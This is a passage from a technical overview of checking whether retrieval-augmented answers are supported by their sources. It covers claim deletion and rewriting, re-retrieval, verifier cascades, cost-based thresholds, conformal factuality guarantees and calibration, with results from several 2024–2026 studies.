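This pattern needs a score for every claim and a record of which words in the answer express it. Some versions choose the threshold statistically, so that the claims they keep stay within a stated error limit. A wrong deletion usually removes one correct detail rather than the whole answer, but it can change the meaning of what remains. For example, the staff assistant might write "Full-time staff get 16 weeks. Part-time staff get a pro rata share of this." If the verifier wrongly rejects the second sentence, the first is still supported, but a part-time employee may conclude that they also get 16 weeks.

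*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deletion with two gentler repairs. It uses 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged as faulty, taken from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. The pipeline split the answers into 7,926 claims and scored each claim with the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, using the yes/no formula given above. It then applied one of these three repairs to the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5.

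- *Deletion* removed the claim.
- *Replacement* substituted the most similar piece of source text, or deleted the claim if the substitute failed a check.
- *Rewriting* had a smaller language model rewrite the claim, and fell back on replacement and then deletion if the new version failed the check.

One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source includes the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

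Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported.

| | No repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

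A larger set of repair actions kept more of each answer but left more answers with unsupported content. This order held under all three judges, but the measured improvement from deletion was 39 points with Qwen as the judge and 4 with Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier, so its figures may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier decisions.

Some of the improvement would occur even with a useless score, because a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment did not include random deletion as a control, but the human annotations allow a rough comparison. Mulakkayala and colleagues matched 6,921 claims to the annotations, of which 1,206 were unsupported. The verifier flagged 2,584 claims, including 1,035 of the unsupported ones. Deleting 2,584 claims at random would have removed about 450 unsupported claims, less than half as many.

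The annotators had not marked the other 1,549 flagged claims, 60% of the total. As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators considered entirely clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of the text in that group. It is unclear how much harm these edits did, because the judges had also called most of the clean answers faulty before repair.

The share of text kept is a poor guide to usefulness. In one case, replacement swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a sentence about its menu, which still counted as retained content. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test whether readers found the repaired answers helpful, so they do not recommend one repair over the others.

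### Revise a low-scoring draft and check it again

```
a = generate(q, E)
tries = 0
while support(q, a, E) < t and tries < k:
    a = revise(q, a, E, feedback)
    tries = tries + 1
if support(q, a, E) >= t: show a
else: abstain
```

A single score does not show what is wrong with a draft, so a useful verifier also gives the reviser the claim that failed and what the evidence lacks. A wrong rejection uses extra model calls and time, and the revision may turn a supported answer into an unsupported one. Each retry also gives an unsupported answer another chance to pass.

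The second check matters because revisions often fail it. In the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the model proposed 1,686 rewrites. The pipeline rejected any that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, and scored the remaining text again. Of the rewrites, 913 (54%) passed.

To make the evidence more explicit, *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model extract only the short facts needed for the question from the retrieved passages. The model drafts an answer and a brief rationale from these facts. A separate prompt scores how well the facts support the draft, and the model revises the draft if the score is below a threshold. In the leave example, the extracted facts would include both "full-time staff get 16 weeks" and "part-time staff get a pro rata share", so the scorer could combine them. PAVE returns a revised answer without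 scoring it again, so it omits the last check in the pseudocode.

Huang and colleagues tested PAVE with GPT-4o mini, using the same retriever throughout. PubMedQA contains medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, and SQuAD contains factual questions whose answers are short phrases in the text.

| Pipeline | PubMedQA accuracy | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly from the passages | 71.2% | 62.4% |
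| Add support scoring only | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| Extract facts and weight them by importance | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| PAVE | 73.3% | 95.1% |

The 32.7-point gain on SQuAD is the largest in the paper, but support scoring alone added only 1.2 points there and 0.7 on PubMedQA. Most of the gain therefore depends on extracting the facts first. The experiment has no version that extracts plain facts without using the score, so it does not show how much the score adds to the full system. PAVE also makes three or four model calls per question, and it was not compared with a simpler method given the same number of calls.

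Answer length probably explains part of the SQuAD result. On 100 examples, the median answer was 71 words with support scoring alone and 2 words with PAVE, the same as the median reference answer. The test credited answers equivalent to the reference phrase, so it may have marked some long answers wrong even though they contained the right fact. On the same examples, PAVE corrected 23 of the scoring-only version's 25 errors and introduced one new error. The low number of new errors suggests that wrong rejections did little damage on this task, where the correct answer is a phrase in the supplied text.

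### Retrieve more evidence when support is low

```
E = retrieve(q)
a = generate(q, E)
while support(q, a, E) < t and searches remain:
    E = E + retrieve(query for the missing information)
    a = generate(q, E)
if support(q, a, E) >= t: show a
else: abstain
```

Another search helps if a necessary passage is missing. But an answer can also score low because the generator misread a good passage or because two passages conflict, and a support score alone does not distinguish these cases. The gate therefore also needs an estimate of what is missing, preferably one specific enough to write a new query. A wrong rejection triggers an unnecessary search and another round of generation. The extra search may also bring in something like the old leave handbook and lead the generator to replace a correct answer with "12 weeks".

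An early version of this idea, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), made the decision before generating anything. It scores each passage for relevance to the question and never checks the answer. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the details. The evaluator is a fine-tuned T5-large model whose scores run from −1 to 1. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the relevant parts of the passages. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines both sources. For one dataset the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded its passages only when all of them scored close to the minimum. The outdated handbook would pass this test because it is highly relevant.

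*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) uses several signals to decide whether to search again. After each search, one call to the verifier estimates four quantities: support for a complete answer, conflict within the evidence or with the draft, uncertainty about the answer, and the gap (the share of required information that still lacks support). The system also uses the relevance of the passages, how much new information the latest search found, and how much of its budget it has used. It uses these signals to calculate the estimates in the following table, then applies the first rule that fits.

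| Estimate | Action |
|---|---|
| Conflict is at least 0.50, or reliability is below 0.30 | Remove bad passages, rewrite the query and search again |
| The chance of a correct answer is at least 0.50 | Answer |
| The chance that one more search will make the question answerable is at least 0.10 | Search again, with a new query if the last search found little that was new |
| None of these | Give the best available answer or abstain |

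In the leave example, the conflict between passage 3 and the others should trigger the first rule. But passage 3 has no date, so the verifier might remove passage 2 instead.

Pu compared several methods on six sets of 100 questions, using the generator gpt-oss-120b. The main measure was F1, here the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer. A single search gave an average F1 of 0.514 and used 2,820 tokens per question. A fixed schedule of repeated searches reached 0.555 with 6,350 tokens, so more retrieval helped even without a decision rule. Pu's version of Corrective RAG scored about the same, 0.553, with 4,970 tokens. BELIEFRAG scored 0.572 with 3,890 tokens. Its saving in tokens is much clearer than its lead in F1, which is small for 600 questions. The fixed schedule did better than BELIEFRAG on two of the six sets.

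Two further experiments separate the effect of the signals from that of the extra retrieval. On questions that need several facts, accuracy fell from 0.680 with the full system to 0.630 when the system removed bad passages without searching for replacements, the same as with no correction. Detecting weak evidence therefore helped only when another search followed. Pu also replaced the estimated chance of a correct answer with estimates from other, comparable cases. Accuracy fell from 0.685 to 0.650 and the average number of searches rose from 1.48 to 1.81, which shows that the estimate itself helped the system decide when to stop.

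That estimate predicts whether the generator will answer correctly. Support is one of its inputs, but the estimate is not a support score, because the generator may answer correctly from memory. A system that must show only supported answers would need a separate check before releasing them. The signals also gave limited protection from plausible false evidence. In a test with deliberately misleading passages, BELIEFRAG gave the true answer to only 30% of questions and the false answer to 25%, while the other methods gave the false answer to 35–41%.

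The check itself added less in a system for reading photographed pages of ancient Chinese books. In *SAGE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) split each draft answer into claims and used a verifier to mark them as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. If evidence was missing, the system planned another round of reading and retrieval, and it abstained if this failed. On questions about historical knowledge, the full system scored 11.81 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 11.23 without the verifier and 6.80 for a model answering directly. Nearly 90% of the improvement thus came from the other parts, such as planning, page reading and retrieval. When the verifier triggered another round, the share of claims it marked as supported rose from 69% to 74%, but Wu and colleagues did not have people check those verdicts.

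### Score segments during generation

```
partials = [empty answer]
until the partial answers are complete:
    write several possible next segments for each one
    add each segment's support to its running score
    keep the B highest-scoring partial answers
show the highest-scoring answer
```

Beam search reranks segments, usually sentences, during generation instead of waiting for whole answers. *Self-RAG* (2023) is the best-known early example. Its generator mixes ordinary text with labels called reflection tokens. Separate labels mark whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports the segment fully, partially or not at all.

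According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a separate critic model inserted these labels into the training examples. The generator then learned to produce them itself, so the system doesn't need the critic to answer questions. For each question, the generator processes up to ten passages in parallel and uses the labels to guide a beam search over segments. The check therefore takes little compute, but the model that writes the answer also grades it. Self-checking can work poorly without such training. In the SAFE experiments described above, generators that checked their own steps did slightly worse than with no check.

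Scoring by segment requires a verifier that can judge unfinished text. For example, "They get a pro rata share" makes sense only with the preceding sentence, and its support may depend on a figure in the next one. The search must also weigh support against other qualities, because a segment copied from a passage is fully supported even if it doesn't help answer the question. If the verifier wrongly gives a segment a low score, the search drops that partial answer and all its possible continuations. The user may then get a worse answer, and nothing in the output shows that the search dropped a better start.

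### Use a cheap check first and a costly verifier for doubtful cases

```
p = cheap_support(q, a, E)
if p >= high: show a
else if p <= low: abstain
else if costly_verifier accepts a: show a
else: abstain
```

This arrangement is called a cascade. The first check can be very fast; the one in *RAGScope* (2026) takes a few milliseconds. To choose which cases to pass on, the system needs an estimate of how likely the first verifier is to be wrong, which is different from how likely the answer is to be supported. If the first verifier gives a supported answer an uncertain score, the only consequences are an extra call to the better verifier and a short delay. If it rejects a supported answer with high confidence, the better verifier never checks it and the user loses the answer, as with a simple gate.

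Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade in which Jev checked all 495 claims and GPT-6 Astra rechecked those where Jev's confidence was low. Balanced accuracy in this table is an average over the benchmark's 11 datasets.

| Arrangement | Claims sent to Astra | Balanced accuracy | False-acceptance rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | None | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 30% | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
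| Astra alone | All | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Sending exactly the claims Jev gets wrong | 20% | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra alone, with no detectable difference in accuracy, but it accepted more unsupported claims. Jev's confidence contributed little to the saving. When Do Rosario and Atef chose a similar share of claims at random, the cost was $2.81, and the accuracy of 73.4% was also indistinguishable from Astra's. Choosing by confidence was 0.7 to 2.5 points more accurate than choosing at random at all six budgets they tried, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

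The last row of the table shows how much a better signal might add, though no real system could achieve it. Jev's probability separates supported from unsupported claims fairly well (AUC 0.868), but its confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes less well (AUC 0.722). The 0.868 figure is therefore not a good measure of a cascade's routing.

If a system mainly needs to keep out unsupported answers, it may be better to send Astra every claim that Jev accepts and release only those that both accept. The results of doing this can be calculated from the published counts for the same 495 claims. Both models accepted 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, a false-acceptance rate of 12.1%, slightly lower than Astra's alone. They also both accepted 206 of the 297 supported claims, or 69%, compared with 73% for Astra alone. Astra would have to check only the 58% of claims that Jev accepted,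 so the cost would be roughly $5 per thousand claims.

A cheap verifier can accept too many wrong answers even when the rest of the cascade works well. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied cascades in which a small model answers maths questions and a stronger model takes over whenever a verifier rejects the answer. On hard questions, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the small model's wrong answers. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. On these figures, about 15% of the correct answers went to the stronger model unnecessarily. The verifiers had no source text to compare the answers with, so the rates may differ when a verifier checks whether a source supports an answer.

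Rajput and colleagues also kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier and varied the model that wrote the answers, this time on easier questions. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, probably because the larger model's mistakes were harder to spot. If the same holds for support checking, developers would need to remeasure the verifier's false-acceptance rate after upgrading the generator.

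## Where should the threshold be set, and what can it guarantee?

A gate can release an unsupported answer or withhold a supported one, and the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose that a supported answer is worth 1 to the user, an unsupported answer is worth $-c$, and abstention is worth 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being supported, releasing it is worth on average

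$$p - c(1-p).$$

Releasing the answer is at least as good as abstaining when this value is 0 or more, which means when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If an unsupported answer does four times as much harm as a supported one does good, then $c = 4$ and the threshold is 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 when $c = 1$ and 0.95 when $c = 19$. The rule treats the support score as a probability, so it works only if the score is calibrated.

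If abstaining is worth $v$ rather than 0, the threshold becomes $(c+v)/(1+c)$. An employee who gets no answer about parental leave may have to spend time finding the policy, which might make $v$ equal to −0.5 and lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. If the question goes to a human reviewer instead, $v$ might be 0.6, which raises the threshold to 0.92. Rejecting a supported answer loses $1 - v$, the difference in value between that answer and what the user gets instead, which is 1.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

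If a supported answer is worth 1, an unsupported answer −$c$ and an abstention 0, a gate does more good than harm only if its selective risk is below $1/(1+c)$, or 20% when $c = 4$. In the invented staff assistant example, the gate at 0.7 released 90 supported and 30 unsupported answers, a selective risk of 25%. Its total value when $c = 4$ is 90 − 4 × 30 = −30, so the company would do better to switch the assistant off.

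### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

A developer with labelled answers can also choose the threshold by trying several. The table extends the staff-assistant example, again with invented numbers, and shows the value for $c = 4$.

| Threshold | Supported answers released | Unsupported answers released | Coverage | Selective risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% | −300 |
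| 0.7 | 90 | 30 | 60% | 25% | −30 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 12 | 44% | 14% | 28 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 4 | 30% | 7% | 40 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 | 15% | 3% | 25 |

The best threshold here is 0.9, although the cost rule gives 0.8 for a calibrated score. Only 20 of the 28 answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 (71%) are supported, so releasing them does more harm than good. The 0.9 threshold also withholds 44 of the 100 supported answers.

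A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises such curves by the area under the curve (lower is better) and by the risk at a fixed coverage such as 80% or 90%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that raising the threshold never increases the risk when the score is calibrated, because a higher threshold removes the answers with the lowest probability of support. If the score ranks answers badly, the risk can rise as coverage falls.

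The estimates become unreliable at high thresholds, where few answers remain. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting a risk based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. Even with the 60 answers released at 0.9, the 4 errors are compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The threshold that looks best on one sample also tends to look better than it is, so the developer should measure its risk again on fresh labelled answers.

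The curve can worsen quickly, as it does for SURE-RAG, the learned rule for combining claim and passage scores. With settings that Qiu and colleagues chose on a development set, its selective risk had already reached 36.0% at 50% coverage. The table gives its risks at three levels of coverage as numbers of answers per 100 questions.

| Coverage | Supported answers released | Unsupported answers released | Value with $c = 4$ |
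|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 32 | 18 | −40 |
| 70% | 32 | 38 | −120 |

Only 7 of the 20 answers added between 30% and 50% coverage are supported, and almost none of the next 20 are. The test set had probably run out of supported answers by then, which would explain why all the methods in this comparison had a risk of 53–55% at 70% coverage. Calibrating the score barely changed the curve. Qiu and colleagues also tried setting thresholds to meet strict risk limits, but too few answers passed for the system to be useful.

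### Combining sufficiency with the generator's confidence

A gate can also use signals other than support, such as whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues found that the 2024 models they tested were poor at deciding for themselves whether to abstain when the passages were insufficient, and that retrieval made them abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved passages but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Smaller models fine-tuned on examples with the answer "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

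Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would be too strict, since the leading models answered many such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers per question and asking the model repeatedly whether they were correct. That many calls would be expensive with commercial models, so they asked those for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression then used the label and the confidence to predict whether the answer was wrong, and the system abstained if the prediction was beyond a chosen threshold.

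On HotpotQA, this raised the accuracy of Gemini's released answers by over 5% at about 70% coverage, compared with using confidence alone. However, the regression predicts correctness, so it can release answers that the model learned in training but that no passage supports. The sufficiency labels came from a small model that processed the evidence in chunks and labelled it sufficient if any single chunk was sufficient. If passages 1 and 2 of the leave policy fell into different chunks, the small model could label the evidence insufficient even though the two passages together answer the question.

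*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on the same questions with good, weakened, missing and misleading evidence. The misleading version replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to the overview in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), explicitly telling these models to abstain works when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. A sufficiency label would not help with misleading evidence either, because passages that clearly state a wrong answer count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. The same overview describes a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence on five levels of sufficiency instead of two. On this benchmark, models answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

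*When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies questions that the available text only partly answers. The right response is to answer the parts the text supports and abstain on the rest, which a gate on the whole answer cannot do.

### Conformal factuality, step by step

Conformal factuality sets a threshold for individual claims, deletes those that fall below it, and provides a statistical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for answers that GPT-4 wrote without retrieval, and others have since applied it to RAG. The method has five steps.

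1. Collect $n$ calibration questions of the kind the system will receive, generate an answer to each, and split the answers into claims.
2. Score every claim, and label each one as supported or unsupported.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only supported ones. If the answer has no unsupported claims, record $-\infty$.
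4. Choose the error rate $\alpha$ to allow, such as 0.2. Sort the $n$ recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the system deletes everything.
5. For each new question, generate an answer, split it, score the claims, and delete those at or below the threshold. This step needs no labels.

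Suppose the staff assistant has nine calibration questions. Two answers contain no unsupported claims, so each is assigned a value of $-\infty$. Each of the other seven is assigned the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, which gives 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.63 and 0.88. To allow an error rate of 20%, the developer sorts the nine values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, which is 0.63.

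An employee then asks about part-time leave, and the assistant writes "Full-time staff get 16 weeks. Part-time staff get a pro rata share of this." The first claim scores 0.91 and the second 0.58. The system keeps the first and deletes the second, so everything it shows is supported but the answer to the question is missing.

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every claim left in the new answer is supported}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

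The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same pool meets this condition. The new answer's highest-scoring unsupported claim is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. In 8 cases out of 10 it scores no higher than the threshold, so the system deletes it along with every other unsupported claim. This argument no longer applies if users later ask different kinds of questions.

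The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the score, so the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random. A better score lets the system delete fewer good claims. Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims by how often they recurred in five other answers to the same question. In their test on biographies, filtering by this score raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims.

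The guaranteed probability is an average over all questions, so it may not hold for each group of users. Suppose three quarters of the staff assistant's questions come from full-time staff and the rest from part-time staff. If its filtered answers are fully supported 95% of the time for full-time staff and 35% of the time for part-time staff, the overall rate is 80%, which meets the 80% guarantee.

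The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give a threshold that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of 50 questions in half 1,000 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of answers that met the standard had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. More calibration questions would reduce this variation. A strict target also needs a minimum number of questions, which is 19 for a 95% target. With the nine in the example, a 95% target would require the tenth value in a list of nine, so the system would delete every claim.

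Finally, an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim.

### How often filtering leaves nothing useful

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method in a favourable single-step setting. They supplied a reference text meant to contain or imply the answer to each question, so retrieval could not fail. The tasks were writing short biographies, solving maths problems and answering factual search queries. At high targets, filtering often left empty or uninformative answers.

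Chen and colleagues separated the filter's damage from weaknesses in the original answers by taking answers that contained enough correct information to settle the question and measuring how many still did after filtering. Scoring the claims with a larger language model did not reliably help, and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the version with 32 billion. On biographies, a small entailment model matched or beat the prompted models with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, with every scorer they compared, only a small share of correct claims survived at high targets.

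Rehman and Yeh tested two more complex kinds of retrieval. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the system searches up to three times and uses what it has found to rewrite each new query. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They also ran Llama with a single search on HotpotQA. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), a language model agent decides after each search whether to search again. They tested this with Llama and GPT-6 Luna on questions from the same three datasets.

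The table gives the results before filtering and at a target of 95%. Ranges cover the six combinations of model and question set.

| | Single search | Multi-hop | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fully supported before filtering | 61.7% | 55.6–76.0% | 64.8–85.3% |
| Claims kept | 11.1% | 4.4–31.1% | 10.7–43.2% |
| Answers with any claim left | 21.0% | 9.7–51.4% | 17.2–60.2% |
| Of these, fully supported | 88.5% | 71.7–95.1% | 89.1–95.6% |

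The experiments were not designed to compare kinds of retrieval directly, so the table does not show which is better. In the multi-hop test, the method reached its target in every combination, with 95.8–97.2% of all answers meeting the standard, but this includes empty answers. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, 96.4% of answers met the standard, but 90.3% of them were empty. Only 71.7% of the answers that still contained a claim were fully supported, compared with 74.3% at the looser target of 85%. Raising the threshold therefore removed most of the remaining answers without making the rest more reliable.

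The score probably caused much of this loss. For each passage, Rehman and Yeh multiplied its similarity to the query by its similarity to the claim, then kept the highest result. This measures whether a claim is on topic, which an unsupported claim can easily be. A verifier trained to recognise support might keep more good claims at the same target.

The small calibration sets also contributed. Each experiment had 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh repeatedly divided into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target uses the last position in the sorted list, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set determines the threshold. The expected success rate is then 30/31, or 96.8%, which is stricter than the developer asked for. More questions would remove this excess. The labels are a further weakness, because the model that wrote the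 answers also judged whether their claims were supported, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those judgments.

A lower target may serve users better. The next table applies the cost rule to GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions in the agentic test. A fully supported answer is worth 1, an answer with an unsupported claim is worth −4, and an empty answer is worth 0. The values per 100 questions are approximate.

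| Target | Answers with any claim left | Of these, fully supported | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 65.3% | −73 |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% | −8 |
| 85% | 63.0% | 82.2% | 7 |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 12 |
| 92.5% | 35.8% | 86.2% | 11 |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 8 |

With these weights, the best targets are 90% and 92.5%, while the strictest target removes most of the answers and improves reliability only slightly. On TriviaQA, the same calculation favours 95%, because many more answers remain after filtering. The calculation can overstate the value of filtering, since it gives full credit to any supported claim that remains, even one that no longer answers the question.

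### Catching a fixed share of real hallucinations

A developer can instead require the gate to catch, for example, 95% of hallucinated answers (those that the documents do not support). The calibration set then consists of hallucinated answers, and the developer sets the threshold so that about 95% of them fail. The drawback is that the gate also rejects some supported answers, and the share it rejects is the false-alarm rate.

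Sinha (2025) measured this cost in *The Semantic Illusion* for a detector that averages three signals: the similarity between the answer's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and those of the documents, an entailment score, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the documents. Sinha tested the detector on one set of synthetic hallucinations and three sets of real ones.

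| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The swapped answers were easy to catch because they had little to do with the document. On a scale where higher means more suspicious, they averaged 0.49 and the supported answers 0.11, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. ChatGPT's hallucinations averaged 0.33 and the supported answers 0.30. Because the hallucinations used the right names and stayed on topic, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them also rejected every supported answer. Lowering the target to 80% of the HaluEval hallucinations helped little, since the detector still rejected 90% of the supported answers.

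The WikiBio and RAGTruth rates are less certain than the HaluEval rate. Only about 8% of the 238 WikiBio texts were free of hallucinations, and the RAGTruth rate comes from 65 supported answers.

Other detectors did better on HaluEval. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 57%. GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge each answer, had a false-alarm rate of 7% but caught 67% of hallucinations. This shows that a language model can use information that embeddings miss, since the embedding-based detector would have a false-alarm rate of about 78% if it also caught 67%. Sinha takes the result as proof that reasoning can solve the task, but GPT-4o mini gave only a yes-or-no verdict, with no threshold to adjust, so the test does not show how many good answers it would reject if it had to catch 95% of hallucinations.

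On HaluEval, the embedding-based gate caught 94.5% of hallucinations, half a point short of its 95% target, but it also rejected every supported answer. The only answers it released were the hallucinations it missed, so its selective risk was 100%. A guarantee about catching hallucinations can therefore hold even when the gate rejects most or all of the supported answers. Before relying on the guarantee, a developer should check how many supported answers pass at the required threshold. If too few do, the developer needs a score that better separates supported answers from hallucinations, because lowering the threshold would give up the guarantee.

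## What goes wrong when the score is miscalibrated?

A developer chooses a threshold using human-labelled answers, then applies it to unlabelled ones. The share of released answers that are unsupported can then be far higher than planned, for any of three reasons.

- *The scale is wrong.* Supported answers still score higher than unsupported ones, but the numbers do not match the frequencies.
- *The share of unsupported answers changes.* The verifier works as well as before, but the generator now writes more answers that lack support.
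- *The ranking breaks.* On a new kind of question or document, supported answers no longer tend to score higher than unsupported ones.

New labels can correct the score's scale without changing the verifier. The pipeline needs a new threshold if the share has changed, and a different score if the current one ranks answers wrongly.

### What the usual measures leave out

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from frequencies. The developer sorts $n$ labelled answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are supported, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

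$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{supported share}(B_m) - \text{average score}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between score and support rate over all answers, but a gate releases only those with high scores. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers score 0.1 and 10% of them are supported, as the score implies. The other 100 score 0.95, but only 70 of them are supported. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which looks excellent. But a gate at 0.9 releases only those 100 answers, so its selective risk is 30% instead of the 5% their scores imply.

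A useless score can have an ECE of zero. If half of all answers are supported and the verifier gives every answer 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated but can't separate supported answers from unsupported ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, therefore reports ECE together with AUROC. This is the AUC used earlier to compare verifiers, and it measures how often a supported answer outscores an unsupported one.

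AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the verifier halved every score. It also stays the same when unsupported answers become more common, because each comparison pairs one supported answer with one unsupported answer. Selective risk depends on both the threshold and the share of answers that are unsupported, so a developer can't calculate it from AUROC.

A score can also have a good AUROC but rank its highest-scoring answers poorly. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) studied semantic entropy, which measures how much a generator's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. On trivia questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.844 for a small Qwen model. But many of the answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. With a Mistral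 model on biomedical questions, the answers accepted under thresholds tuned to strict error targets had error rates well above those targets. Semantic entropy measures the generator's confidence rather than support, but a verifier that gives many answers the same top score would have the same problem.

Phillips and colleagues instead report a target calibration error. They tune the threshold to a target risk on one set of answers, measure the actual risk on another, and average the gap between the two risks over targets from 5% to 30%. This is much closer to what a gate's developer needs to know.

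### Scores on the wrong scale

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the probability that a language model states for its forecasts with a confidence score from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The two scores rank the forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. However, only 70% of the forecasts stated at 0.93 were correct, and 44% of those stated at 0.75. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the classifier. A developer who released the forecasts stated at 0.93 because they expected 7% of them to be wrong would find that 30% were.

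The usual repair is to learn a conversion from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling replaces the score $s$ with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of labelled answers. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It can follow more complicated patterns, but it also overfits more easily.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores an answer by the share of its checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out answers, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also found Platt scaling the safest default for scores from language-model judges. Isotonic regression overfitted when the judges produced only a few distinct values.

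As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling doesn't reorder the answers, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. The developer learns the risk at each threshold but doesn't get better answers at the same coverage. Changing the threshold may not help much either if the scores take few values. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested eight tools that check citations, and for seven of them the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 points over the default of 0.5.

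### A changed share of unsupported answers

Selective risk can rise even when the verifier stays the same, as in the example of the badly documented department. Suppose a gate always accepts 90% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidate answers as the supported share falls.
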